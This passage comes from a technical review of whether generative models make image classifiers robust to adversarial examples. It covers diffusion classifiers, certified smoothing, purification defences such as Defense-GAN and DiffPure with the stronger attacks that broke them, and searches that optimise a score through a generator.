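Suppose the model of class 1 is exact, and the model of class 0 spreads its probability evenly over the ball of radius 1.01. In 3,072 dimensions, only about 5 × 10^−14 of that ball's volume lies inside radius 1. If the true fraction of images inside radius 1 is 10^−4 for class 0 and 10^−8 for class 1, the model confidently labels everything there as class 1. Because so few images lie there, the model's average log-likelihood is only about 0.001 nats below that of a perfect model (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Yet an attacker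 can move almost any class 0 image inside radius 1 with a change of at most 0.01, and the model then assigns that image a higher likelihood.

This example depends on the high dimension. In 20 dimensions, about 82% of the ball would lie inside radius 1, so the same model of class 0 would fit the data very badly. The example rules out a general guarantee that generative classifiers are robust, but it is weaker evidence against them when the classes really are low-dimensional.

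### Diffusion models as classifiers

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, classify photographs with a diffusion model that accepts a class label as an extra input. Their system scores each class in three steps:

1. It adds random noise ε to the image at many different levels t.
2. The network, given the class, predicts the noise that was added.
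3. The score is minus the average squared error of these predictions, with a weight for each noise level.

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. The score approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y), so this again applies Bayes' rule, assuming the classes are equally common.

Their full system, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 over five steps to reduce the error that the network makes without a class label. This is a form of purification that makes the image more probable.

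The table gives results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. JEM is the kind of model that agreed best with people on CIFAR-10.

| System | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network adversarially trained in L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
| Network adversarially trained in L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 0.01 |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.01 |
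| Diffusion scores alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| Adjustment and an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 0.10 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier, faster version | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier, slower version | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% | 9.86 |

The faster version uses a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once. It scored 75.67%, compared with 75.28% for the most robust adversarially trained model in the *RobustBench* ranking. With only 512 test images, the margin of error is nearly four percentage points, so the two results are indistinguishable.

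Most of the L-infinity robustness seems to come from the adjustment, which gives an ordinary classifier 71.68% accuracy. The diffusion scores add only four points to that in the faster version. Without the adjustment, the scores reach 35.94% in L-infinity but do much better in L2, where they beat the L-infinity-trained network.

Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack, but computing the exact gradient through five steps of the adjustment needed too much memory, so they approximated it by treating the adjustment as if it left the image unchanged. With a single step, the approximation was nearly as effective, reducing accuracy to 69.92%, compared with 69.53% for the exact gradient. They also tried adversarial images that already had a low prediction error, so that the adjustment would not change them, but this attack was weaker.

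Another test used a distortion that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. It reduced the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 2.93%, while the diffusion scores alone kept their clean accuracy of 93.55%. Since the attack did not change the accuracy of the diffusion scores at all, it may not work well against that system.

In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the faster network to predict labels directly. It classified 82.48% of clean test images correctly but had no robustness. The robustness therefore depended on training the network to predict noise, since the architecture and the repeated noisy evaluations did not provide it on their own.

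They also work out how a diffusion model would classify images if it had fitted the training and test images exactly. Its score for a class depends on a weighted average of the differences between the input and the real images of that class, with most of the weight on nearby ones. This classifier reached 100% accuracy under attack. This is expected because the model has stored the clean version of every test image, and Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are well separated. The result shows that comparing distances works when the model of each class is accurate, but not that a diffusion model can become that accurate from the training images alone.

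### A guarantee from noise

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that no attack within a certain L2 radius of an image can change the classifier's answer. The diffusion score averages over random noise, and a small change in the image barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the class probabilities can't change quickly. This argument alone can't guarantee a radius above 0.39, and the average guaranteed radius was only 0.156.

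To get a larger radius, they combined the diffusion classifier with randomized smoothing, here a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the image. If the winning class gets a share of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the label can't change within an L2 distance of

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

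The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images for this to work. The best version denoises each copy without a label, then adds more noise and denoises it again under each class. It chooses the class whose results best match the first one. It classified 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images correctly with a guarantee that no change within an L2 distance of 0.25 would alter the answer. The figure fell to 70.7% for a distance of 0.5 and 38.2% for 1.0. Denoising the copies and then applying the earlier diffusion classifier gave 68.8% at 0.25.

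Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, these figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so they are much stronger evidence of robustness than accuracy measured against a list of attacks. But a guarantee for the usual L-infinity budget would need an L2 radius of 1.74, and the method takes about a billion network evaluations per image.

Without such a proof, a diffusion model's robustness is hard to measure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to the models' internal randomness and the large amount of computation needed for full gradients.

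Other recent work uses diffusion models to help ordinary classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains small classifiers on the internal features of a diffusion model and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. This takes much less compute than scoring every class at every noise level, but the result is again a feed-forward classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) keeps adversarial training but also uses diffusion models to generate extra training images and to align the classifier's features with those of a diffusion model. Together, these consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

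### Does a short code make the difference?

ABS is robust to L2 attacks and has codes of only eight numbers, but its evaluation doesn't compare different code lengths. Li and colleagues compared codes of 16, 32, 64 and 128 numbers in three of their models on MNIST. DBX became clearly less robust to L-infinity attacks as the code grew. GBY showed a weaker trend in the same direction, and GBZ showed no clear trend.

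The short code therefore helped most in DBX. DBX has no generator, so the code can't have helped there by limiting what a generator can produce. The result also conflicts with Alirezaei and Tasdizen's diagnosis, because the feed-forward model became more robust as it compressed its input more.

Other models did well without a short code. One simple model, which has no decoder either, places a small Gaussian cloud around every training image of a digit. It was the second-best match with people on MNIST but came last on CIFAR-10.

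The diffusion classifiers work directly on pixels with full-dimensional noise, so they have no limited range that could exclude the fooling images, and step 4 of the argument doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't assume a manifold either. Their first bound depends on the number of pixel values, D, only through √(2/π) + 2/√D, which is 0.83 for CIFAR-10 and approaches 0.80 as the image grows.

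Fetaya and colleagues' main model also has a full-length code, because it transforms each image into a code reversibly. Changes within an L2 distance of 0.13 fooled both its detector and its classifier on every CIFAR-10 image, while the smoothed diffusion classifier is guaranteed to withstand changes of up to 0.5 on 70.7% of images. Two models with full-length codes can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

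The low dimension of the images themselves could still matter. The smoothed classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.25 to every value. This noise has an L2 length of at least about 14, eight times that of the largest perturbation in the usual L-infinity budget. The classifier can still label up to 91.2% of clean images correctly because the pixels of a photograph are highly redundant, which lets a denoiser recover the content. If natural images varied freely in all 3,072 directions, no denoiser could do this. The success of diffusion classifiers is therefore consistent with the manifold assumption, but they exploit it by learning to remove noise and don't need a generator with a low-dimensional code.

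## Does passing an image through a generative model first remove the attack?

Purification replaces each incoming image with a similar generated one before an ordinary classifier labels it. If the generative model can't produce the attacker's changes, they don't reach the classifier. Of the defenses based on this idea, purification needs the least computation, because a purifier runs once per image while a diffusion classifier has to score every class separately. A purifier also works with any classifier.

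The separation guarantee doesn't cover this design, because the label still comes from an ordinary network instead of a comparison of distances.

### Projection onto a GAN's range

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) is the best-known GAN version, and it works like Invert and Classify without the rejection step. It uses a GAN trained on clean images. For each new image, the system searches for the closest image the GAN can generate, taking 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. The classifier then labels the closest match found.

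The projection should remove the part of a perturbation that is perpendicular to the generator's range. It can also remove real detail that the GAN never learned to generate, so a poorly trained GAN lowers accuracy on clean images too. A search with too few steps reproduces the image badly, but Samangouei and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell again after too many steps, because the search began to reproduce some of the perturbation.

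In the first tests, accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 98.9% across four MNIST classifiers and three attacks that used full knowledge of the defence, compared with 1.7% to 33.1% for the undefended classifiers. But one of these classifiers kept 98.8% accuracy under a single-step attack with full knowledge, and only 91% to 93% when the attacker computed the same attack on a substitute network. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the full-knowledge attack was probably using a bad gradient. Samangouei and colleagues considered it a strength that an attacker has to compute gradients through the whole search, but this makes fooling images harder to find without showing that none exist.

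*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested the idea of perfect projection separately from the actual system. Perfect projection would leave any image the GAN can generate unchanged, so an attacker would only need a generated image that is close to the original and that the classifier mislabels. A search through the GAN's codes always found one. Its average L2 distance from the original was about 2.1, only about 1.5 times the 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier.

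The actual system labelled these images correctly, because its imperfect search replaced them with slightly different ones. A second attack, aimed at the whole system, reduced accuracy to 55%. Jalal and colleagues then looked for generated images that the classifier still mislabels after the search has shifted them a little, and accuracy fell to 3%. With the search settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended, accuracy was 5%.

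These attacks could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 4.0, or about 36 brightness steps per pixel. That is large for MNIST, but the original tests allowed up to 8.4. Some of Defense-GAN's apparent robustness came from errors in its search, so a more accurate search could have made it easier to fool.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen consider the feed-forward classifier at the end to be the critical difference between Defense-GAN and their own system.

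### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Their system, DiffPure, works in three steps:

1. It mixes the incoming image x with random noise n, giving √α × x + √(1 − α) × n.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise a little at a time.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

For the main CIFAR-10 test, α is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps per pixel value relative to the image. The attacker can change each value by at most eight steps. The noise should therefore mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then fills in new detail. Too much noise also masks the features that distinguish a frog from a truck. As Nie and colleagues increased the noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

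Two theorems support the design. One proves that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean images, but it doesn't establish how close they are when the noising stops. The noise is large in total because it spreads over 3,072 directions. Along the direction of the perturbation, its typical length is only 0.17, while the perturbation's length can be up to 1.74. The noise alone therefore can't hide the longest perturbations, and the defence depends on the denoiser ignoring what remains of them.

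The other theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it can't be used to show that purification brings the image closer to the original. At the noise level above, the bound exceeds 13 in L2, about the distance between a typical CIFAR-10 image and the average image, so it is too loose to guarantee that purification preserves the image's class.

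On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on 512 test images, about five percentage points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, three classifiers kept between 40.9% and 44.4% accuracy. When the denoising steps were deterministic, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 39.86%. This drop could mean that random noise protects the classifier, or only that it makes the gradient harder to estimate.

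Nie and colleagues also compared several purifiers on photographs of faces, where the classifier had to detect eyeglasses. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and used an approximate gradient.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN, encoder followed by search | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN, search only | 97.76% | 10.80% |
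| GAN, encoder only | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| DiffPure | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The three purifiers that best preserved clean accuracy did worst under attack. The autoencoder probably reproduced the images so faithfully that it reproduced the perturbations too. A purifier has to discard detail to be useful, but it has no information about which details matter for the label.

### Better gradients, lower figures

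Computing an exact gradient through about a hundred denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs much less memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process. Switching from adjoint to direct gradients in the same kind of attack lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%.

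A plain gradient attack that averages over the randomness was much stronger than AutoAttack with direct gradients, which left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy. AutoAttack is a good standard test for fixed networks, but in its usual form it can overstate the robustness of a randomized one.

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a purifier that guides denoising to keep the result similar to the input. Under an older attack with approximate gradients, guidance made almost no difference. Under the new attack, GDMP had 38.44% accuracy without guidance, 24.06% with its standard guidance, and 6.88% with guidance that compares image structure. Accuracy on clean images rose in the same order, from 87.70% to 93.75%. As with the face purifiers, preserving more of the image left more of the attack in place.

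Purification even weakened classifiers that were already robust. An adversarially trained network's robust accuracy dropped from 69.03% to 58.24% when a diffusion model purified its inputs, and to 52.97% when the purifier used more noise. Nie and colleagues had reported that this combination improved robustness, but they measured it with the adjoint method.

### DiffBreak

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further faults in the gradients of earlier tests. Some tests averaged over too few random runs. In others, rounding caused the forward and backward calculations to evaluate the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times. Tests of guided purifiers ignored how the input affects the output through the guidance.

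They also object to judging an attack by a single purified copy of the final image. If the classifier mislabels a fifth of the purified copies of an attacked image, a single-copy test will record the attack as a failure four times out of five. But someone who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having it mislabeled at least once.

Kassis and colleagues therefore use two stricter measures. For worst-case robustness, the system fails if the classifier mislabels even one of ten purified copies at any step of the attack. For majority-vote robustness, the system's answer is the most common label among the ten copies. The table shows how the figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 changed.

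| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint or approximate gradients, one copy | 70.64% to 74.38% | 75.59% |
| Lee and Kim, direct gradients, one copy | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten copies | 39.45% | 16.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten copies | 17.19% | 7.03% |

The last two rows are for a larger classifier, on which Lee and Kim measured 51.13% with DiffPure. The figure with voting is lower than that, even though voting should make the system harder to fool, so the stronger attack must account for much of the drop.

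The worst-case figures are harder to interpret because they count a failure if the classifier mislabels any of an image's many random copies. Some of these errors happen by chance, since DiffPure's clean accuracy in this test was 89.06% and the classifier sometimes mislabels a purified image even without an attack. The majority vote is a fairer measure of what a careful user could achieve, although it takes ten times the computation. With 256 test images, its margin of error is about six percentage points. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under attack was between 29.7% and 32.8% with a vote over eight copies.

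Kassis and colleagues used a different kind of change, which is smooth and spreads over whole regions of the image. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet. They limited the perceived difference between the original and altered images instead of a norm, so we can't compare these results directly with the 39.45%. They took the limit from earlier work, and a test with people would be better evidence that the altered images keep their class.

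### Which premise fails?

Defense-GAN always outputs an image in the generator's range, so it can fail without the generator producing anything unusual. The classifier mislabels some images in that range, including some that are close to ordinary digits. This contradicts premise 2, at least if the range approximates the manifold well.

Diffusion purifiers can fail in more ways. The purified image might be a natural picture of a frog that the classifier gets wrong, a convincing picture of a truck, or an image off the data manifold. In the last case, premise 3 fails because the model's outputs don't stay close to natural images.

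Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack makes the generative model itself fail. The denoiser is a trained network whose output at each step depends on the image it receives, so an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole system also chooses the path that the denoising takes. The attack makes the purifier produce samples from what they call an "adversarial distribution". Defenders often treat purification as a fixed filter, which leaves out this effect.

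The theorem formalises this by treating the denoiser's weights as if they depended on the input, although the actual weights never change. It also doesn't bound how far an attacker can push the output, and much the same reasoning would apply to any differentiable system, including a robust one. So I think the theorem explains how the attack works but doesn't prove that purification has to fail.

The experiments support the explanation better. With accurate gradients, a plain attack on DiffPure did about as well as two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. Majority-vote accuracy under the three attacks was 39.45%, 39.45% and 38.28%. If ordinary gradients couldn't influence the purifier, the specialised attacks should have done clearly better.

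Results from Lee and Kim's combined system also point to the purifier as a weakness. An adversarially trained classifier tolerates many changes of up to 8/255, so it should have stayed about as robust if purification only made the attacker's change smaller. Instead, its robustness fell by at least ten points. Some of the loss may come from detail that purification destroys even without an attack, but the rest suggests that the attacker used the purifier to make a larger change than the budget allows.

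MimicDiffusion takes the idea further by generating a new image from pure noise and using the input only for guidance, so none of the attacker's pixels pass directly into the result. The original paper reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues explain that its test missed the gradient through the guidance, which was the attacker's only way to influence the output. With that gradient included, the attack could steer the generated image through the guidance, and accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% in the worst case.

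We can't tell from these accuracy figures whether a misclassified frog image still looks like a natural frog after purification, or has become a natural truck or an unnatural image. Asking people to label the purified images would help. A better classifier could fix the error if the image still looks like a natural frog, but not if purification has produced a truck or an unnatural image.

### Replies from defenders

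Lee and Kim tried to improve purification by running eight rounds of noising and denoising, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against 8/255 attacks from 46.84% to 55.82%, still about ten points below the best adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet at 4/255, their purifier reached 42.15%, three points above the best adversarially trained network they tested. They combined ten purification runs for each prediction, but their tests predate DiffBreak's more accurate gradients.

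Defenders also point out that adversarial training protects mainly against the type of change used in training. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept only 4.8% accuracy under a distortion that shifts pixels slightly. DiffPure kept 55.0% in their own test with this distortion. Such narrow protection is a weakness of adversarial training, but the DiffPure figure relied on the adjoint method, so the gap may be much smaller.

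Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, use generators that build an image from several latent codes. The early codes control coarse features, such as the shape of a face, and the later ones control fine detail. Their purifier encodes the image, draws a fresh random set of codes, and mixes the two at each level i:

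zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) × (code from the image) + αᵢ × (random code).

If αᵢ is small for the coarse codes and large for the fine ones, the purified image keeps the features that should decide the class and gets new fine detail. An attacker then has to change the coarse codes while keeping the change to the pixels too small to see. This is a sensible way to handle the trade-off between preserving the image and removing the attack. The autoencoder that scored 0% in Nie and colleagues' test also had several levels of codes, but the purifier in that test kept the fine detail instead of replacing it.

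The encoder is again the weak point, because a tiny change to the pixels may still greatly alter the coarse codes. The division into coarse and fine is also less clear than the argument implies. Serez and colleagues tried 512 random settings of the αᵢ on each of three tasks and measured how closely accuracy followed the coarse-to-fine pattern. The correlation was 0.61 for recognising 100 people, but only 0.27 for labelling faces male or female and 0.21 for sorting cars into four types.

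The tests were moderately strong. Serez and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the purifier and averaged the gradients over up to 32 random runs, but their main comparison used two older attacks on 100 images per task, with AutoAttack only in an appendix. Their purifier was competitive but not the best. Adversarial training did very well on the male-or-female task, and an autoencoder trained specifically for purification generally did best on the other two. Two of the tasks had few classes because the generators reconstructed images too imprecisely for finer distinctions. Since the purifier draws random codes, it also needs to be tested on many purified copies of each image, as in DiffBreak.

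### Generated images as training data

A generative model can also help during training. A diffusion model produces millions of extra labelled images for adversarial training, and the finished system is an ordinary feed-forward classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares such classifiers on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

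| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2, with features aligned to the diffusion model's | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The networks and the length of training differ between rows, so the generated images don't account for the whole gain. The ImageNet results allow a better comparison because they include the same network trained with and without generated images. At 4/255, adversarial training alone gave a ConvNeXt-B network 49.40% robust accuracy. Adding four million generated images raised this to 54.34%, and aligning its features with those of a diffusion model raised it to 56.42%.

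The generator's mistakes do much less harm when it only supplies training images. A badly drawn frog is one poor example among millions, and an attacker can't make the generator draw another once the classifier is in use. The classifier is also much easier to test, because it has no random steps or long denoising process to hide the gradient.

But this use doesn't rely on step 4 of the argument. The attacker can still submit images that the generator could never produce, and the classifier resists them because adversarial training prepared it for such changes. The diffusion model adds variety to the training data. For CIFAR-10, it learned only from the dataset's own images, yet its samples helped the classifier generalise better to new images.

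The low-dimensional part of the argument doesn't explain the gains either. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also measured how many directions in its final features a CIFAR-10 classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11, and adding feature alignment raised it to 15, though both changes made classifiers more robust.

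## Does searching only among generated images avoid fooling a scoring model?

The second use of a generator is to search for an image that a scoring model s rates highly. Without a generator, the search runs over pixels:

maximise s(x) over all images x.

With a generator, it runs over codes:

maximise s(G(z)) over all codes z.

How much the restriction to generated images helps depends on which codes the search may use and on whether the generator itself stays fixed.

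### What the generator takes out of the search

Both searches usually follow a gradient. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values, and let J be the matrix that records how much each pixel value changes as each number in the code increases. The gradient with respect to the code is then

Jᵀg.

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes the part of g perpendicular to the generator's range, so the search can't exploit the scoring model's sensitivity to changes the generator can't make. With 20 code numbers and 3,072 pixel values, a randomly directed g has only about 8% of its length along the range. The code search would then raise the score about one-twelfth as much as the pixel search for the same amount of change to the image.

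In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024) show the difference on real networks. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image latent diffusion model, to find images that strongly activate a single unit in an ImageNet classifier. They compared the results with those of an earlier method that has no generator. Each cell gives the unit's activation, followed by the classifier's confidence in the class.

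| Class | Original photograph | Search without a generator | Search through Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, first example | 2.24 / 93% | 9.76 / 0% | 5.74 / 99% |
| Fiddler crab, second example | 1.31 / 86% | 10.06 / 0% | 3.10 / 95% |
| Prairie chicken, first example | 3.23 / 87% | 14.07 / 62% | 5.88 / 97% |
| Prairie chicken, second example | 3.28 / 57% | 14.51 / 80% | 6.78 / 80% |

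The search without a generator reached much higher activations, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns. The search through Stable Diffusion added sand around the crabs and dry grass around the birds, which revealed what the units respond to. Part of the activation gap comes from an extra penalty that kept the Stable Diffusion search from changing the animal.

A better scoring model can also make the results recognisable. For example, pixel searches scored by a robust CIFAR-10 network turned noise into images of horses and dogs.

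### Classifier guidance

Diffusion models can also use a score while they generate. At each step, an ordinary diffusion model moves the noisy image x_t in a direction that makes it more probable. Classifier guidance adds a second direction, which raises a classifier's confidence in the desired class:

∇ log p(x_t) + w × ∇ log p(frog|x_t).

With w = 0, the classifier has no influence. With w = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the model generates random images from its distribution of frog images. A larger w favours images that the classifier scores as especially frog-like, even if they are less realistic.

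Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, give a common formula for the same trade-off with any score r. It looks for the distribution of images p that maximises

(average of r under p) − λ × KL(p‖p₀),

where p₀ is the generator's original distribution and the KL divergence measures how far p has moved from it. The solution makes the probability of each image proportional to

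p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/λ).

If r is the logarithm of the classifier's probability for "frog", this becomes p₀(x) × p(frog|x)^(1/λ), so 1/λ does the job of w.

Suppose the original model produces one bizarre image for every million good ones, and the scoring model rates the bizarre images 5 points higher. At a weight of 1, the ratio of bizarre to good images rises by a factor of e^5, or about 150, so bizarre images are still very rare. The two kinds are equally common at a weight of about 2.8. At a weight of 4, the ratio rises by a factor of e^20, and bizarre images outnumber good ones by almost 500 to 1. The generator therefore makes it harder to fool the score, but a large enough weight always overcomes this unless p₀ is exactly zero for the bizarre images.

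Guidance is difficult in practice because ordinary classifiers are not trained on half-finished, noisy images. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) describes two usual solutions. Developers can train a classifier on noisy images, or estimate the finished image in a single denoising step and classify that. The estimate is often poor early on, when the image is mostly noise.

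Wallace and colleagues instead search over the starting noise. Their method generates a complete image, scores it, adjusts the noise to improve the score, and repeats this 10 to 50 times. Each repetition takes about 45 seconds, so one image takes between 8 and 38 minutes, compared with six seconds without guidance.

### The "maximally facelike" image

The difference between sampling and searching was central to an online debate about AI risk. One writer pointed out that face generators almost never leave out a nose, and suggested that AI systems might learn human values just as well. A critic replied that the real test was whether the "maximally facelike" image would look human.

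Defenders of image generators objected that they don't maximise anything of the kind. A discriminative model learns the boundaries between categories, which takes far less information than learning what realistic images look like. Its highest-scoring image is nonsense because it isn't trained to represent the space of real faces. A generative model learns the low-dimensional geometry of that space, and guidance combines the two models. More training makes the generator's images more realistic and the discriminative model better at recognising the target, so neither improvement pushes the images towards nonsense. One participant noted that setting all of a face generator's code numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives a normal face.

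The critics answered that drawing a typical face doesn't optimise for anything, so it can't show that a score is safe to optimise. The zero code is the most probable code, but the face it produces need not have the highest score. Someone who wants a very good essay, rather than the most typical one, has to rely on a score that can tell good essays from bad. They predicted that a harder search against the discriminator would produce something horrifying. They accepted that guidance keeps images realistic, but said it does so by accepting a lower score in exchange for typicality. That loss matters little for faces, since the user wants a typical face, but much more if the goal is something better than, or unlike, anything in the training data.

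Both sides agreed that turning the guidance weight up far enough produces bizarre images. The defenders said developers can avoid such a badly chosen setting and can keep retraining the scoring model as the generator improves. The critics thought ambitious uses would push developers towards that setting. I think the critics are right that good samples are no evidence of a robust score, but the defenders are right that a system can get useful results without maximising its score. Whether a particular task needs more optimisation than its score can withstand is an empirical question that we can't answer by studying face generators.

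One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on everything except faces would be very hard to guide into drawing good faces. Wallace and colleagues ran a milder version of this test. They used specialist classifiers to guide Stable Diffusion towards bird species, dog breeds and aircraft that were rare or absent in its training data, then measured the FID between the results and real photographs of each class, where lower is better.

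| Method | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance with one-step estimates | +6.1% | +0.27% | +13.7% |
| Search over the starting noise | −3.2% | −5.3% | −0.4% |

The search helped a little, but ordinary guidance made the images worse. The gains were smallest for aircraft, which differ mainly in subtle structural details. An unfamiliar warbler also resembles other birds much more than a face would resemble anything in a world without faces, so these results give the prediction some support but don't settle it.

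### A fixed generator with ordinary codes

The safest way to search is to keep the generator fixed and try only codes like those it received in training. The images should then look natural, and the quality of the result depends on how accurately the scoring model rates them.

This can be made exact. Let q(x) be the true quality of an image, and suppose that s(x) differs from q(x) by at most e on every image that the allowed codes can produce. If x̂ is the allowed image with the highest score and x\* is the one with the highest true quality, then

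q(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − e ≥ s(x\*) − e ≥ q(x\*) − 2e.

The search therefore loses at most 2e, however hard it optimises. But the condition has to hold for every allowed image, so a low average error is not enough. Suppose the scoring model greatly overrates one generated image in 100,000. Someone who draws 100 random images and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 0.1% chance of drawing an overrated image, but with a million draws it is almost certain. A gradient search can find one much sooner.

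Wallace and colleagues' experiments come close to this case. After every step, they rescale the starting noise to its original length to keep it typical, and they limit the size of each change. In one test they raised CLIP's score for how well the image matched the text, then scored the resulting images with a CLIP model from a different developer. The second model's scores were 2.6% to 3.1% higher than with ordinary guidance. People also judged the images to match the text more often. On a set of strange prompts, the success rate was 11.3% higher than for unguided Stable Diffusion.

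They also edited real photographs to get the highest score from a model of aesthetic quality. Five people judged each of 96 edited photographs and approved the results significantly more often than edits made with ordinary guidance. But these searches were short, so the experiments don't show what happens when a search continues until the scores are far above those of any real photograph.

Earlier latent searches had shown that classifiers make mistakes on generated images, and Augustin and colleagues found mistakes that carry over to real ones. They searched for pictures that CLIP confidently assigned to a class and a second classifier did not. For "waffle iron", the search produced a realistic waffle with no iron, which CLIP labelled "waffle iron" with nearly 100% confidence. CLIP also labelled spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoons" and stone bridges "steel arch bridges".

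Augustin and colleagues then looked up real photographs of the same kinds of scene, and CLIP made the same mistakes on most of them. It also labelled 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts as "steel arch bridge". So a search for the image that CLIP scores highest as a waffle iron may return a realistic picture of a waffle, because the generator keeps the image realistic but can't correct CLIP's scoring errors.

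### A fixed generator with extreme codes

A GAN with a low-dimensional code cannot generate most images, whatever code the search chooses. But it was trained only on codes from a particular random distribution, usually a Gaussian. Training doesn't constrain the output for a code whose norm is ten times that of any code used in training, so the image may be far from the data manifold.

Diffusion models have a more basic problem. To edit photographs, Wallace and colleagues used an exactly reversible version of the diffusion process, which can turn any picture into starting noise and back. Every input to this process has a corresponding starting noise, including inputs that fool the scoring model, so the process excludes nothing. In a latent diffusion model, the decoder still limits the final image somewhat, but the rest of the protection comes from keeping the noise typical.

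A code's length is not enough to show whether it is a typical random draw. A code of 3,072 random Gaussian numbers almost always has a length within 2 of 55.4. A code in which every number is exactly 1 has the same length, but no one would ever draw it at random. Tang and colleagues found that their search sometimes left the generator's learned distribution and gave high scores to images that the original model would not produce, so they added a penalty for improbable noise.

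Their method can also choose the fresh noise that some samplers add at every step:

x_{t−1} = (the model's estimate) + σ_t × z_t.

With 100 steps, the search controls roughly 100 times as many numbers as the image representation contains. If it is allowed to choose extreme values of z_t, it can push the image almost anywhere and override the model's estimate.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the noise was still not enough to keep images faithful to their prompts. They ran Tang and colleagues' method for 50 steps on several scores. When the prompt asked for a fly and the score measured aesthetics, the method produced an attractive image with no fly in it. When the score measured darkness, the image became almost completely black, and the white cat in the prompt disappeared.

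Zhai and colleagues' explanation is that two nearly identical noise vectors can give very different images, so closeness between codes doesn't guarantee closeness between images. Their own method penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of finished images has moved:

−r(x) + β × KL(images from the new noise‖images from the original noise).

It reached lower scores than Tang and colleagues' method, but people preferred its images in 80.3% of direct comparisons.

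The two examples don't quite support the diagnosis. A black picture is the darkest possible, so its darkness score is correct. The aesthetic score doesn't measure whether the picture contains a fly, so an image without one can deserve its rating. Both scores omit part of what the user asked for, which would be a problem even if every code were typical. The unnatural textures and oversaturated colours that Zhai and colleagues also saw are better evidence that the search left the range of natural images.

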